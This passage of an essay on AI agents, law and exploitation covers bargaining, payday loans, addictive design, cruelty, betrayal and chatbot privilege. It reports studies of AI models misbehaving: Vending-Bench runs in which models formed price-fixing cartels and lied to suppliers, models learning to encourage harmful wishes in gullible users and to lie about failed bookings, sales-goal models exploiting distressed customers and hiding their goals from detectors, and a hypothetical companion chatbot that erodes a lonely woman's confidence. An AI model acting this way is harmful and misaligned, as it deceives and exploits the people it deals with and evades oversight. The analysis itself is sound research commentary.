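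Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market. This may not contradict the result on dominance from Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. They gave everyone the same model, so only the instructions could differ, and with 120,000 negotiations they could detect effects too small to show up in a few hundred.

An owner can get a better deal like this without any agent lying or breaking a law. Sometimes the other side reveals too much. The agent that bought the bike for $65 had announced in its advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend. People may well do the same with a shop's assistant. A customer tells it her budget so that it can help her choose a washing machine, and it then haggles with her over the price. A law-bound agent working for the shop could use what she told it, unless privacy law or a promise about her data prevented it.

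Agents can also lose out in bargaining. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Lies in the vending business

Vivid evidence of how models behave when told to make money comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers and haggling with them by email, and scores it on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to each other. According to BusinessDay, Claude Opus 4.6 was told in February 2026 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance.

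Much of what the models then did would be illegal in a real business. Price-fixing is the clearest case, since American law makes it a crime for competitors to agree on prices, even reasonable ones. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one Arena run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it does. If so, the model behaves more like O'Keefe and colleagues'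 henchman than like a law-bound agent.

The lies to suppliers were mostly illegal too, because they went beyond bluffing about price. According to Claude World, a website that summarised the February results, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after telling one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" when it had been buying elsewhere. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. Opus 5.5 had knowingly made a false statement of fact, and the supplier relied on it and lost money. These weren't slips of memory, because the testers count a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that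 it made the number up.

Refunds are harder to classify, because refusing one is unlawful if the snack was faulty but lawful in many places if the customer just regretted buying it. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both refused refunds to customers. Hardly anyone would sue over two dollars in either case.

Other ruthless acts in these runs were probably lawful. Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals who had run out of stock. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, which would be fraud only if it lied about the prices. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 and took their customers. The illegal part was the agreement. Competition law exists so that sellers will undercut each other, and no court would hear a cartel member's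 complaint that another member had broken their agreement.

These runs show what models will do under heavy pressure to earn, in a world that some of them recognized as simulated. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the simulated suppliers are adversarial. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper describing the test in November 2026 and suspected that customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained timidly and came twelfth. A real company's purchasing agent might behave better or worse.

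Dishonesty wasn't necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught in a lie, had the best average score, $15,515, while Opus 5.5 invented quotes and made $9,235. Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a model can refuse to collude and still cheat its suppliers.

A law-bound agent would have done neither, but it could still have got the soda cheaply. Opus 5.5 wrote that its current supplier charged $1.00. The agent could instead have written that $1.00 was the most it could pay, which would have been just as false but lawful in most negotiations.

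## Profiting from vulnerable people within the law

John Locke discussed a case much like Cicero's in a short paper on prices, *Venditio* (1661). He thought a merchant could fairly sell corn in a famine town at the going price there, provided people could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that normally costs £100 because the captain can't refuse. The seller exploits the captain, which means he takes unfair advantage of the captain's situation. He does this without deceiving or manipulating him, since the captain knows what he is paying and reasons well enough.

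Courts sometimes refuse to enforce unfair rescue deals made at sea. In 1903 an English judge rejected a deal in which a tug master had offered ships in danger "£1,000 or no rope", and awarded £200 instead. On land, courts rarely reopen a deal only because one side was desperate, and a seller can often profit from someone's debts, loneliness or failing memory without breaking any law.

### When both sides gain

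The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gains about $999,000 from the sale, while the seller gains less than $1,000. So if exploitation meant taking too much of the surplus, she would be exploiting him.

Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) instead compared the price with what the water would fetch in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. With a dozen sellers on the same dune, it would cost a few dollars. By this test, charging far more takes unfair advantage of her, even though she gains more than the seller does. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds the test conservative, according to Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*. Her criticism is understandable, since a competitive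 market may pay poor people very little. Sample judges a deal by whether it meets the weaker party's basic needs, but that is hard to apply to small purchases, because someone buying an apple can't work out what share of the seller's living costs to pay.

The hiker's case also raises a puzzle that is easier to see in a less desperate one. Suppose a man drives to a town after a hurricane and sells generators at three times the usual price, while his neighbour stays at home and sells nothing. The buyers agree to the price and would rather have a generator than not, and nobody blames the neighbour. How can the seller have acted worse than the neighbour, who helped nobody? According to the *nonworseness claim*, he can't have, because if someone has a right not to deal with another person, dealing can't be worse than not dealing, as long as both sides consent, both benefit and the deal harms nobody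 else.

We could accept the claim and think worse of the neighbour. That is plausible in the desert case, where walking past with a spare bottle of water would be monstrous, but hardly anyone has a duty to sell generators.

A better reply is that a right to refuse a deal doesn't include a right to make it on any terms. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines someone who can save two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting it crush his arms. He is allowed to refuse, but if he accepts the injury, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though saving one is better than saving none. So an act can be wrong even when doing nothing would have been permissible and worse for the person affected. The comparison isn't exact, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice from the rescuer, while charging a fair price reduces the seller's income. The argument is strongest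 against sellers who could charge much less and still make a decent profit.

Defenders of the deal can also point to consent. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is morally valid in many standard cases, and that if valid consent makes a transaction permissible, those cases aren't wrong. Consent shows that the seller didn't steal from his customer, but it is harder to see how it shows that he treated her decently when he set the price by how badly she needed the thing.

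We can't infer from any of this what the law should do. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders shouldn't prevent it. A ban on expensive generators may leave people without power. A price cap does better if the seller has no competitors and would still sell at the lower price.

### Fifteen dollars per hundred

A payday loan is a small loan, often of $500 or less, that falls due on the borrower's next payday. Fees run from $10 to $30 per $100, and $15 is common, according to CFPB's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?*, a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance. For a two-week loan, the annual rate is

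(15 / 100) × (365 / 14) = 3.91, or 391%.

On a credit card at 30% a year, the same $100 would cost a little over a dollar for two weeks.

An annual rate fairly describes a two-week loan if the borrower keeps renewing it, though lenders object that it is a silly way to describe so short a loan. Some states let borrowers renew by paying only the fee when the loan falls due, which extends the debt for another two weeks. On a $300 loan the fee is $45, so a borrower who renews *n* times pays $45 × (*n* + 1) in fees and still has to repay the $300.

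| Renewals | Weeks in debt | Total fees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $45 | $345 |
| 1 | 4 | $90 | $390 |
| 6 | 14 | $315 | $615 |
| 12 | 26 | $585 | $885 |
| 25 | 52 | $1,170 | $1,470 |

After fourteen weeks she has paid more in fees than she borrowed. Failed payments add to the cost. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against such loans, reports that half the borrowers in an 18-month CFPB study of loans from more than 330 lenders incurred bank penalties averaging $185.

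Federal law mostly requires disclosure, so a lender must state the annual rate before the borrower agrees. Congress has capped rates at 36% for active-duty service members and their dependants, but has barred the CFPB from setting a general cap. In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule declaring it an unfair and "abusive" practice to make payday loans without checking that borrowers could afford to repay. In 2020, under new leadership, it withdrew that finding. The surviving part of the rule limits repeated attempts to take money from a borrower's account, and in March 2025 the CFPB said it would not prioritise enforcing those limits.

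States differ much more. About twenty states and the District of Columbia keep out all or nearly all payday lenders, usually by capping annual rates at 36% or less. Florida allows the loans but forbids renewals and makes borrowers wait 24 hours between loans. Charging 391% is a crime in New York, while lenders in Texas can charge uncapped fees if they register as brokers.

Economists disagree about whether payday loans hurt borrowers. *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (Melzer 2011) looked at states that prohibited payday lending and compared households near a state that allowed it with households farther away. Among families earning $15,000 to $50,000, access to the loans raised the share who had trouble paying bills by about 25%. *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (Morse 2011) compared Californian communities with and without payday lenders after natural disasters. Foreclosures rose by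 4.5 per 1,000 homes in the following year, but the presence of lenders prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of these. Both findings can be right, because a loan may help someone through a one-time emergency and still harm someone whose wages never cover the rent.

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), by Hunt Allcott and co-authors, reports an experiment on whether customers of a large payday lender could predict their own repeat borrowing. On average, they put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, and the true figure was 74%. Only the least experienced quarter were clearly too optimistic. But borrowers would also pay a premium for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests they wanted help to stop borrowing. In the paper's model, banning the loans makes borrowers worse off, but limiting repeat borrowing may make them better off.

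This partly answers the objection that regulating such loans is paternalistic. A ban overrides the judgment of adults who mostly know what they are doing, but a limit on renewals can help a borrower carry out her own plan. The $15 fee may pass Wertheimer's test, since lenders compete and many customers default. The better complaint is against a lender who depends on the seventh fee for income, knowing that the customer wanted to stop after the first.

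### Products that are hard to put down

Many people want to stop using their phones, too. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from a randomised experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Participants used their phones less when the researchers gave them a way to limit their use.

Three features of social media make stopping harder. The first is variable rewards. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons peck persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks, and slot machines pay out on the same principle. Most posts are dull, but the next one might be wonderful. Endless feeds remove the bottom of the page, where a reader would otherwise have to decide whether to go on. Engagement optimisation then picks the posts. In simplified form, software estimates how likely a user is to react to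 each one and ranks them by a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share)

From 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, though Facebook later cut the weight to zero. A formula like this can't distinguish someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. for enjoyment from someone who does it because she can't face going to bed.

American law long placed few limits on such designs, partly because Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A young woman who said she had become addicted as a child sued over the platforms' design rather than users' posts. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming her mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark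 jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

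If the verdict stands, companies will have to treat some of these designs as a legal risk. But the case involved a child and serious harm, and an adult who loses two hours a night to his phone and is only a little sadder as a result would have a much weaker case.

Companion chatbots have similar incentives, and knowing how they work may not protect people. In a focus group described in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants who recognised a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn in by it.

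### Models that find susceptible users

A company can exploit its most vulnerable customers without anyone deciding to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes language models trained to win approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, 2% of users were gullible or over-dependent and approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

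Even a small group of susceptible users can raise a model's average approval if the model can tell them apart from other users. Let *p* be the share of users who are susceptible, *g* the approval the model gains by encouraging one of them, and *l* the approval it loses by encouraging anyone else. A model that encourages everybody changes its average approval by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. If *p* is 2%, this lowers its average approval unless *g* is at least 49 times *l*. A model that encourages only the susceptible users raises its average approval by *pg*.

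Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the change. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of their trips. The users were simulated, and real developers may be more careful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in commercial use, reports that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The model's developers decided against training directly on such signals, but still use them to help rank possible replies.

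More recent studies find that widely used models also treat vulnerable people differently. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stories from an internet forum, first as a stranger's and then as the user's own. One came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when told that the juror was the user, who had been feeling sad, it called satisfaction at the outcome understandable.

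Even without any information about mood, the models withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of the criticisms they had made of strangers. A note that the user had been lonely raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points on average, while a note about distress raised it by 10.3 and one about joy by 7.8, so much of the effect may come from mentioning feelings at all. Withholding criticism from a lonely person becomes profitable if it keeps them subscribed, though it isn't exploitation by itself.

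In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 AI models recommended to a customer, then told the model to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to get her to choose the voucher, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

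Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. To measure targeting, the researchers compared the replies to each message with the replies to one that said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. In the nine open-source models, the sales goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for comfortable ones, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For the newest Gemini model, the gaps were 21.6 and 19.4 points. Whether customers had anyone to talk to made no difference to the increase.

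OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rarely behaved this way, pushing the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether customers follow such advice, but they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues. In that experiment, advisers with a hidden goal multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, and people still rated those advisers as helpful.

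Regulators would struggle to police this from transcripts alone. Trained detectors could usually spot an exploitative reply. But when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether a sales push came from the company or the model.

### What a law-bound agent could sell

Human salespeople exploit customers as well. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) examined a matchmaking service whose staff sold to parents who were under emotional pressure. The staff routinely claimed scarcity to hurry them, and some elderly parents bought on impulse late at night. A company can choose to do better. In a field trial reported in *Selling in the Wild* (2026), an AI sales agent used prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of its messages, and complaints were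 no higher than without an agent. It also cost six cents per conversation, against $3.40 for a human, so small customers and small contracts are now worth pursuing.

A law-bound agent could time its lawful tactics for when a person is vulnerable. Suppose one works for a payday lender in Texas and sees that a borrower's rent is due on the 1st but her wages arrive on the 3rd. On the 1st, it could offer to renew her loan, stating the annual rate as the law requires but not mentioning that her credit union makes small loans at 28%.

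Failing memory is also visible in financial records. Lauren Nicholas and colleagues (2020) found that people later diagnosed with dementia were more likely to miss bill payments as early as six years before the diagnosis. An agent with those records might notice the decline before the family did. American courts can generally undo a contract if the other side had reason to know that the customer couldn't understand it, so a law-bound agent wouldn't sell a confused customer a complicated annuity. It could still sell him the same commemorative coin every month, if he understands each purchase when he makes it and has only forgotten the last one. Elder abuse laws might cover the worst cases, but probably not the sale of a few coins.

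Lonely people get even less protection, and the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't list loneliness. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility varied with the wording and context of a message, so an agent has reason to look for the right moment as well as the right customer. A companion agent could learn that a widower talks to it most in weeks when his daughter doesn't ring, and offer him a premium plan in one of those weeks.

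He might reply that the companionship is worth $20 a month to him and is nobody else's business. That is a good argument against taking his chatbot away, but it doesn't excuse the timing of the offer. If the seller waited until he was having a better week, he could still buy the plan, and he might find that he didn't want it.

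## Cruelty and betrayal in personal relations

A seller who waits for a lonely widower's worst week wants the man's money and may not care whether he suffers. The brother who writes to his sister about her dead son wants to hurt her. American law has a tort for deliberate cruelty, but it is so narrow that most people who are cruel to someone they know run no risk of liability under it. People who betray a friend or a spouse are usually even less likely to be held liable.

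### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

The tort has four elements, according to LSU Law Center's *Elements of Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*:

1. The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.
2. The conduct was extreme and outrageous.
3. It caused the plaintiff emotional distress.
4. The distress was severe.

The second element is very hard to meet. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, conduct is outrageous enough only if people would regard it as "utterly intolerable in a civilized community". Malice isn't enough, and the tort excludes "mere insults". The Restatement says that people must put up with some rough language and that bad-tempered people need a way to let off steam. This reasoning is sensible for a shouting match, but less so for a letter that a man has planned for a week.

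It would help the sister's case that her brother knew she was grieving. UpCounsel's *Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* explains that courts consider whether the defendant exploited a known vulnerability, repeated the conduct or abused a position of authority. Even so, one letter would rarely be enough.

In 1981 Kansas's highest court rejected a woman's claim against her former doctor, who had approached her as she waited for an operation and told her he didn't like her. According to LexPlug's brief of *Roberts v. Saylor*, the court found him insulting and inconsiderate but not outrageous, partly because the two already disliked each other. It also found that her distress wasn't severe. She had been upset, nervous and scared, but had needed no further medical or psychiatric care. Because the distress must be severe, someone who bears cruelty well has a weaker claim than someone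 who breaks down.

Courts took a long time to accept the tort. *American Road Serv. Co. v. Inmon*, a 1980 Alabama decision, quotes three reasons for the delay: fear of invented or trivial claims, distrust of the evidence, and the difficulty of limiting liability. These resemble the practical reasons for leaving adultery and broken promises alone. The third is still a good reason, because nobody can say in advance exactly how nasty a person is allowed to be.

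The U.S. Supreme Court had the same worry in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the 2006 funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for IEDs". They stood on public land about a thousand feet away, according to *Snyder v. Phelps*, a summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. Middle Tennessee State University's *Snyder v. Phelps* adds that they were peaceful and followed police orders. Snyder's father sued and won $5 million at trial, but the Supreme Court held by eight to one that the First Amendment protected the picketers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the signs mainly addressed public questions, and that jurors asked to decide what is "outrageous" might punish opinions they disliked. Justice Alito, the only dissenter, thought the church could have made its case in countless other ways without attacking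 a family at a funeral.

*Snyder* would do little to protect a man who torments someone in private, because the Court gives speech on purely private matters less protection. He is more likely to escape liability because the tort's elements are hard to prove.

### The same words at home and at work

Suppose a man quietly tells his wife, most evenings for two years, that she is stupid. He corrects her grammar in front of guests and tells her that her friends find her tiring. She stops seeing them, then drops an accounting course she enjoyed. He never hits her, threatens her or takes her money.

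In the United States she would probably lose a lawsuit. The repetition would help her, but courts are wary of judging marriages. In *Hakkila v. Hakkila* (1991), a New Mexico appeals court threw out an award to a woman whose husband had insulted and demeaned her for years and had sometimes been violent. The judges feared that a lower threshold would lead to lawsuits in ordinary divorces and expose couples' most private lives in court. Illinois's highest court was more receptive in *Feltmeier v. Feltmeier* (2003), but that plaintiff alleged years of beatings as well as insults. The woman in this example was not beaten, and the fact that she still goes to work every day makes severe distress harder to prove.

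In England, a husband who repeatedly tells his wife that she is worthless may be committing a crime. Government guidance gives this as an example of controlling or coercive behaviour. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes such behaviour an offence if it is repeated or continuous, the two people are "personally connected", it has a serious effect on the victim, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily life. The maximum sentence is five years.

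The lost friends and the abandoned course are evidence that he disrupted her life, but prosecutors would still have to show that he was controlling or coercing her and wasn't just an unpleasant husband. Much of the evidence would be her word against his.

Now suppose her team leader at an insurance office says the same things to her, just as quietly and for as long. Section 76 doesn't apply, because it covers only partners, former partners, relatives and parents of the same child. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 does cover colleagues, but in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords said that courts applying it should distinguish oppressive conduct, grave enough to be criminal, from the ordinary upsets of working life. A court might treat a quiet sneer every day as either.

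American discrimination law would help her if the team leader picked on her because of her sex, race or religion, but a manager who belittles everyone alike can escape it. She could still sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In *GTE Southwest v. Bruce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company whose supervisor had bullied his staff for two years. That supervisor had screamed obscenities and charged at people with his fists clenched, so the ruling may not help the victim of a quieter bully.

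There are reasons for a stricter rule at home than at work. A wife can't easily leave a man who humiliates her if they share a house, a bank account and children, and managers have to be able to tell people that their work is bad. But an employee who needs her salary can't easily leave either, and a manager can criticize her work without calling her stupid.

### Putting cruelty first

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued for "putting cruelty first", which means treating it as the worst thing people do to each other and as wrong in itself, whether or not it breaks a divine command or some higher rule. On her view, we can see what is wrong with the husband's conduct by looking at what he is doing to his wife, without first deciding which of her rights he has violated.

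Shklar had mainly physical cruelty in mind, but she also described a "moral cruelty" that is more than hurting someone's feelings. It is "deliberate and persistent humiliation" that eventually leaves the victim unable to trust herself or anyone else. The marriage fits this description well. After two years the woman rehearses her sentences before she says them, and she believes what her husband told her about her friends. A court that takes his remarks one at a time will find each of them trivial and miss their combined effect. Section 76 comes closer to the wrong Shklar described because it requires repeated or continuous behaviour.

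The philosopher John Kekes objected that cruelty isn't always the worst vice. An official who signs thousands of death warrants out of mere obedience may not want to hurt anyone, and yet do far more evil than the husband. Kekes seems right, but that doesn't make the husband's conduct any better.

Shklar feared governments most, because they have police and prisons, and officials who investigate marriages can be cruel too. Someone who puts cruelty first therefore has to compare the husband's cruelty with what the state might do to stop it before supporting more legislation.

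### Secrets between friends

Like cruelty, betrayal is usually lawful, though the law protects some confidences. The leading English test comes from *Coco v A N Clark* (1968). Marco Coco had designed a moped engine and discussed it with a manufacturer, which broke off the talks and produced a moped of its own. Mr Justice Megarry held that a claim for breach of confidence has three elements:

1. The information has the necessary quality of confidence, so it can't be something everyone knows.
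2. The person received it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The person used it without authority, to the detriment of whoever confided it.

Coco didn't get the injunction he wanted, because he hadn't shown clearly enough that he met the first and third elements.

Friends, like manufacturers, can owe a duty of confidence. In *Stephens v Avery* (1988), a woman had told a friend in confidence about her sexual relationship with another woman, and the friend took the story to a newspaper. The judge refused to throw out the woman's claim. Since 2004, English courts have also protected private information that no one promised to keep secret.

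Suppose a woman tells a friend over lunch that she once spent a month in a psychiatric hospital, and asks her not to repeat it. The friend tells four people at a party. In England the friend may well have broken the law, but hardly anyone would sue over it, because a trial costs a great deal and more people may learn the secret from it. If the secret were only that the woman can't stand her sister-in-law, she would have no case. The judge Robert Megarry said that courts shouldn't protect "trivial tittle-tattle", however confidential.

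In most American states the friend would not be liable even for revealing the more serious secret. The usual privacy claim requires publicity, which means telling the public at large or something close to it, and telling four people at a party isn't enough. American courts do enforce confidences against doctors, banks and people who have signed nondisclosure agreements. Neil Richards and Daniel Solove, in *Privacy's Other Path* (2007), trace the difference to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, which turned American lawyers' attention towards strangers and newspapers and away from people who break a trust.

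### Affairs and promises

The law used to intervene more in romantic relationships. A group of torts mockingly called "heart balm" let people sue over broken engagements and interference in marriages. One was breach of promise to marry. Another was criminal conversation, which despite its name was a civil claim against someone who had slept with the plaintiff's spouse. A third, alienation of affections, required the plaintiff to prove that the spouses had loved each other and that the defendant had wrongfully destroyed that love.

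Indiana abolished most of these claims in 1935, and most other states followed. England abolished the last of its own in 1970. Reformers objected that people used the claims for blackmail, since a threat to sue could ruin a reputation even if the story was false. The claims also grew out of the idea that a husband owned his wife's companionship. North Carolina is among the few states that still allow alienation suits, and in 2018 a judge there ordered a man to pay his lover's husband about $8.8 million. In such a case the husband sues the lover, although his wife is the one who promised to be faithful.

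Abolition was probably right, but it leaves a deceived husband with little recourse except divorce, and many divorce courts no longer consider who was unfaithful.

Contract law does equally little for most promises between friends. Suppose a man promises a friend free use of his cottage in August, but in July he rents it to someone else for the same dates. The common law generally enforces a promise only if the other person gave or promised something in return. An American court may make an exception if the friend reasonably relied on the promise, for instance by buying flights, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. If she loses only the holiday, she has no claim.

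### What betrayal damages

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he wouldn't have betrayed them by sleeping in one day, because they relied only on his habits. On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on her goodwill and letting her get into a position where she could hurt you, believing she won't.

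Baier thought philosophers had paid too much attention to contracts, which suit wary strangers of roughly equal power. A contract spells out what each side must do and what happens if they don't, so neither has to trust the other very far. A friend who hears a secret has no such terms to follow, and must judge for herself whether it would be all right to tell a doctor or her own husband. That discretion is part of what makes her a friend, and it's also why a court would struggle to say exactly when she had misused it.

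Avishai Margalit's *On Betrayal* (2017) explains why the damage from betrayal can be much greater than any loss that someone could prove. Margalit distinguishes our "thick" relations with family and friends, with whom we share a past, from our "thin" relations with strangers. He argues that betrayal damages the thick relation itself and gives the person betrayed a reason to reconsider what it ever meant. A husband who learns of a year-long affair also has to rethink the holiday the couple took that summer.

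Margalit's account fits marriages better than it fits a lawyer who sells a new client's secret. "Betrayal" is the natural word for what the lawyer did, even though the two may have met only once. Baier's account covers this case easily, because the client made herself vulnerable by trusting the lawyer. It also seems the better guide to AI assistants, which hear a great deal from people they have little history with.

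### What an assistant could say to someone in distress

Suppose the woman whose husband belittled her has left him. At two in the morning she tells a companion chatbot that she is starting to think he was right about her. The chatbot is a law-bound agent whose principal, the company that makes the app, wants her to keep subscribing. It replies that she can be hard work, that most people wouldn't have the patience for her, and that she is lucky to have found someone who doesn't mind. Over the following months it casts a little doubt on each new friend she mentions.

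This is close to what her husband did, but Section 76 was written for couples and families, and an app company isn't personally connected to its customer. An American court might give weight to her known vulnerability, but the agent never insults or threatens her, and it can stop short of anything a juror would call outrageous. A false claim about a friend might be deceptive under consumer law, but "She didn't sound very interested in you" is only an opinion. Europe's bans on manipulation might cover the worst of this conduct if a regulator could prove significant harm.

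Laws written for chatbots concentrate on suicide. Early ones in California and New York mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to offer crisis resources, such as a hotline, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). In California, companion chatbots may not engage with users unless the operator maintains a safety protocol, according to a state Senate committee analysis. The crisis duties matter in an emergency, but they don't apply to a woman who is miserable and says nothing about wanting to die.

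A general rule against upsetting users would be a bad remedy. A man who asks why his children have stopped calling may need to hear that it's because of his drinking, even though the answer will hurt. An honest adviser tells him for his own sake, whereas the companion agent hurts the woman because a person with no confidence is less likely to leave.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. If higher courts disagree, companies may be able to use arguments like those in *Snyder*, though a private conversation about one woman's marriage is hardly a matter of public concern.

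### Whether chats with AI are privileged

The woman has told the chatbot things she has told nobody else. If she and her husband fight over custody of their children, his lawyers may ask for the transcripts. She can refuse if they are privileged, meaning a court may not force anyone to disclose them. Conversations with lawyers and psychotherapists are usually privileged. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that diaries and talks with close friends aren't, however intimate.

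The first American ruling to address the question at length went against the user. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover them, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed. Quoting the legal scholar Ira Robbins, Rakoff added that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. He thought no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude.

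Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. He lost on that too, since his lawyers hadn't asked him to consult Claude and the documents didn't reflect their strategy.

Six weeks later a magistrate judge in Colorado disagreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer. Judge Dominguez Braswell held that his work with AI could be protected work product, because someone who represents himself is both party and advocate. She also rejected the idea that people give up all privacy when a company stores their words, since companies store email too. She thought chatbots give users more reason to expect privacy, because they "simulate empathy, foster trust" and invite people to confide. Morgan still had to name the tool he had used, and she barred him from putting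 the employer's confidential documents into ordinary consumer chatbots.

Rakoff and Dominguez Braswell drew nearly opposite conclusions about trust. Rakoff looked at what the company owes the user, and he was right about that, because a machine's sympathetic tone puts no professional duty on anyone. But Dominguez Braswell better described why people talk to chatbots as they do, since few of them are thinking about a privacy policy late at night.

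Most of the later rulings have favoured users. By the summer of 2026 courts had issued at least eight opinions on AI and confidentiality in about four months, and no appeals court had reviewed any of them, according to a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* (2026). In June a judge of the Texas Business Court protected most of the ChatGPT conversations that a company's representative, who wasn't a lawyer, had held before a lawsuit (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The same month a judge in Nassau County, New York, quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a user's records (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

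But these rulings protect people who are preparing for litigation, and wouldn't cover what the woman said about her marriage before she thought of going to court. *Person is Having Convo with an AI*, a Columbia journal article, warns that therapist-patient privilege doesn't cover therapy sessions with an AI, and that the other side can seek the transcripts in disputes over custody, disability or injury. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that defence lawyers in one lawsuit against social media companies obtained a teenager's ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. It adds that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years.

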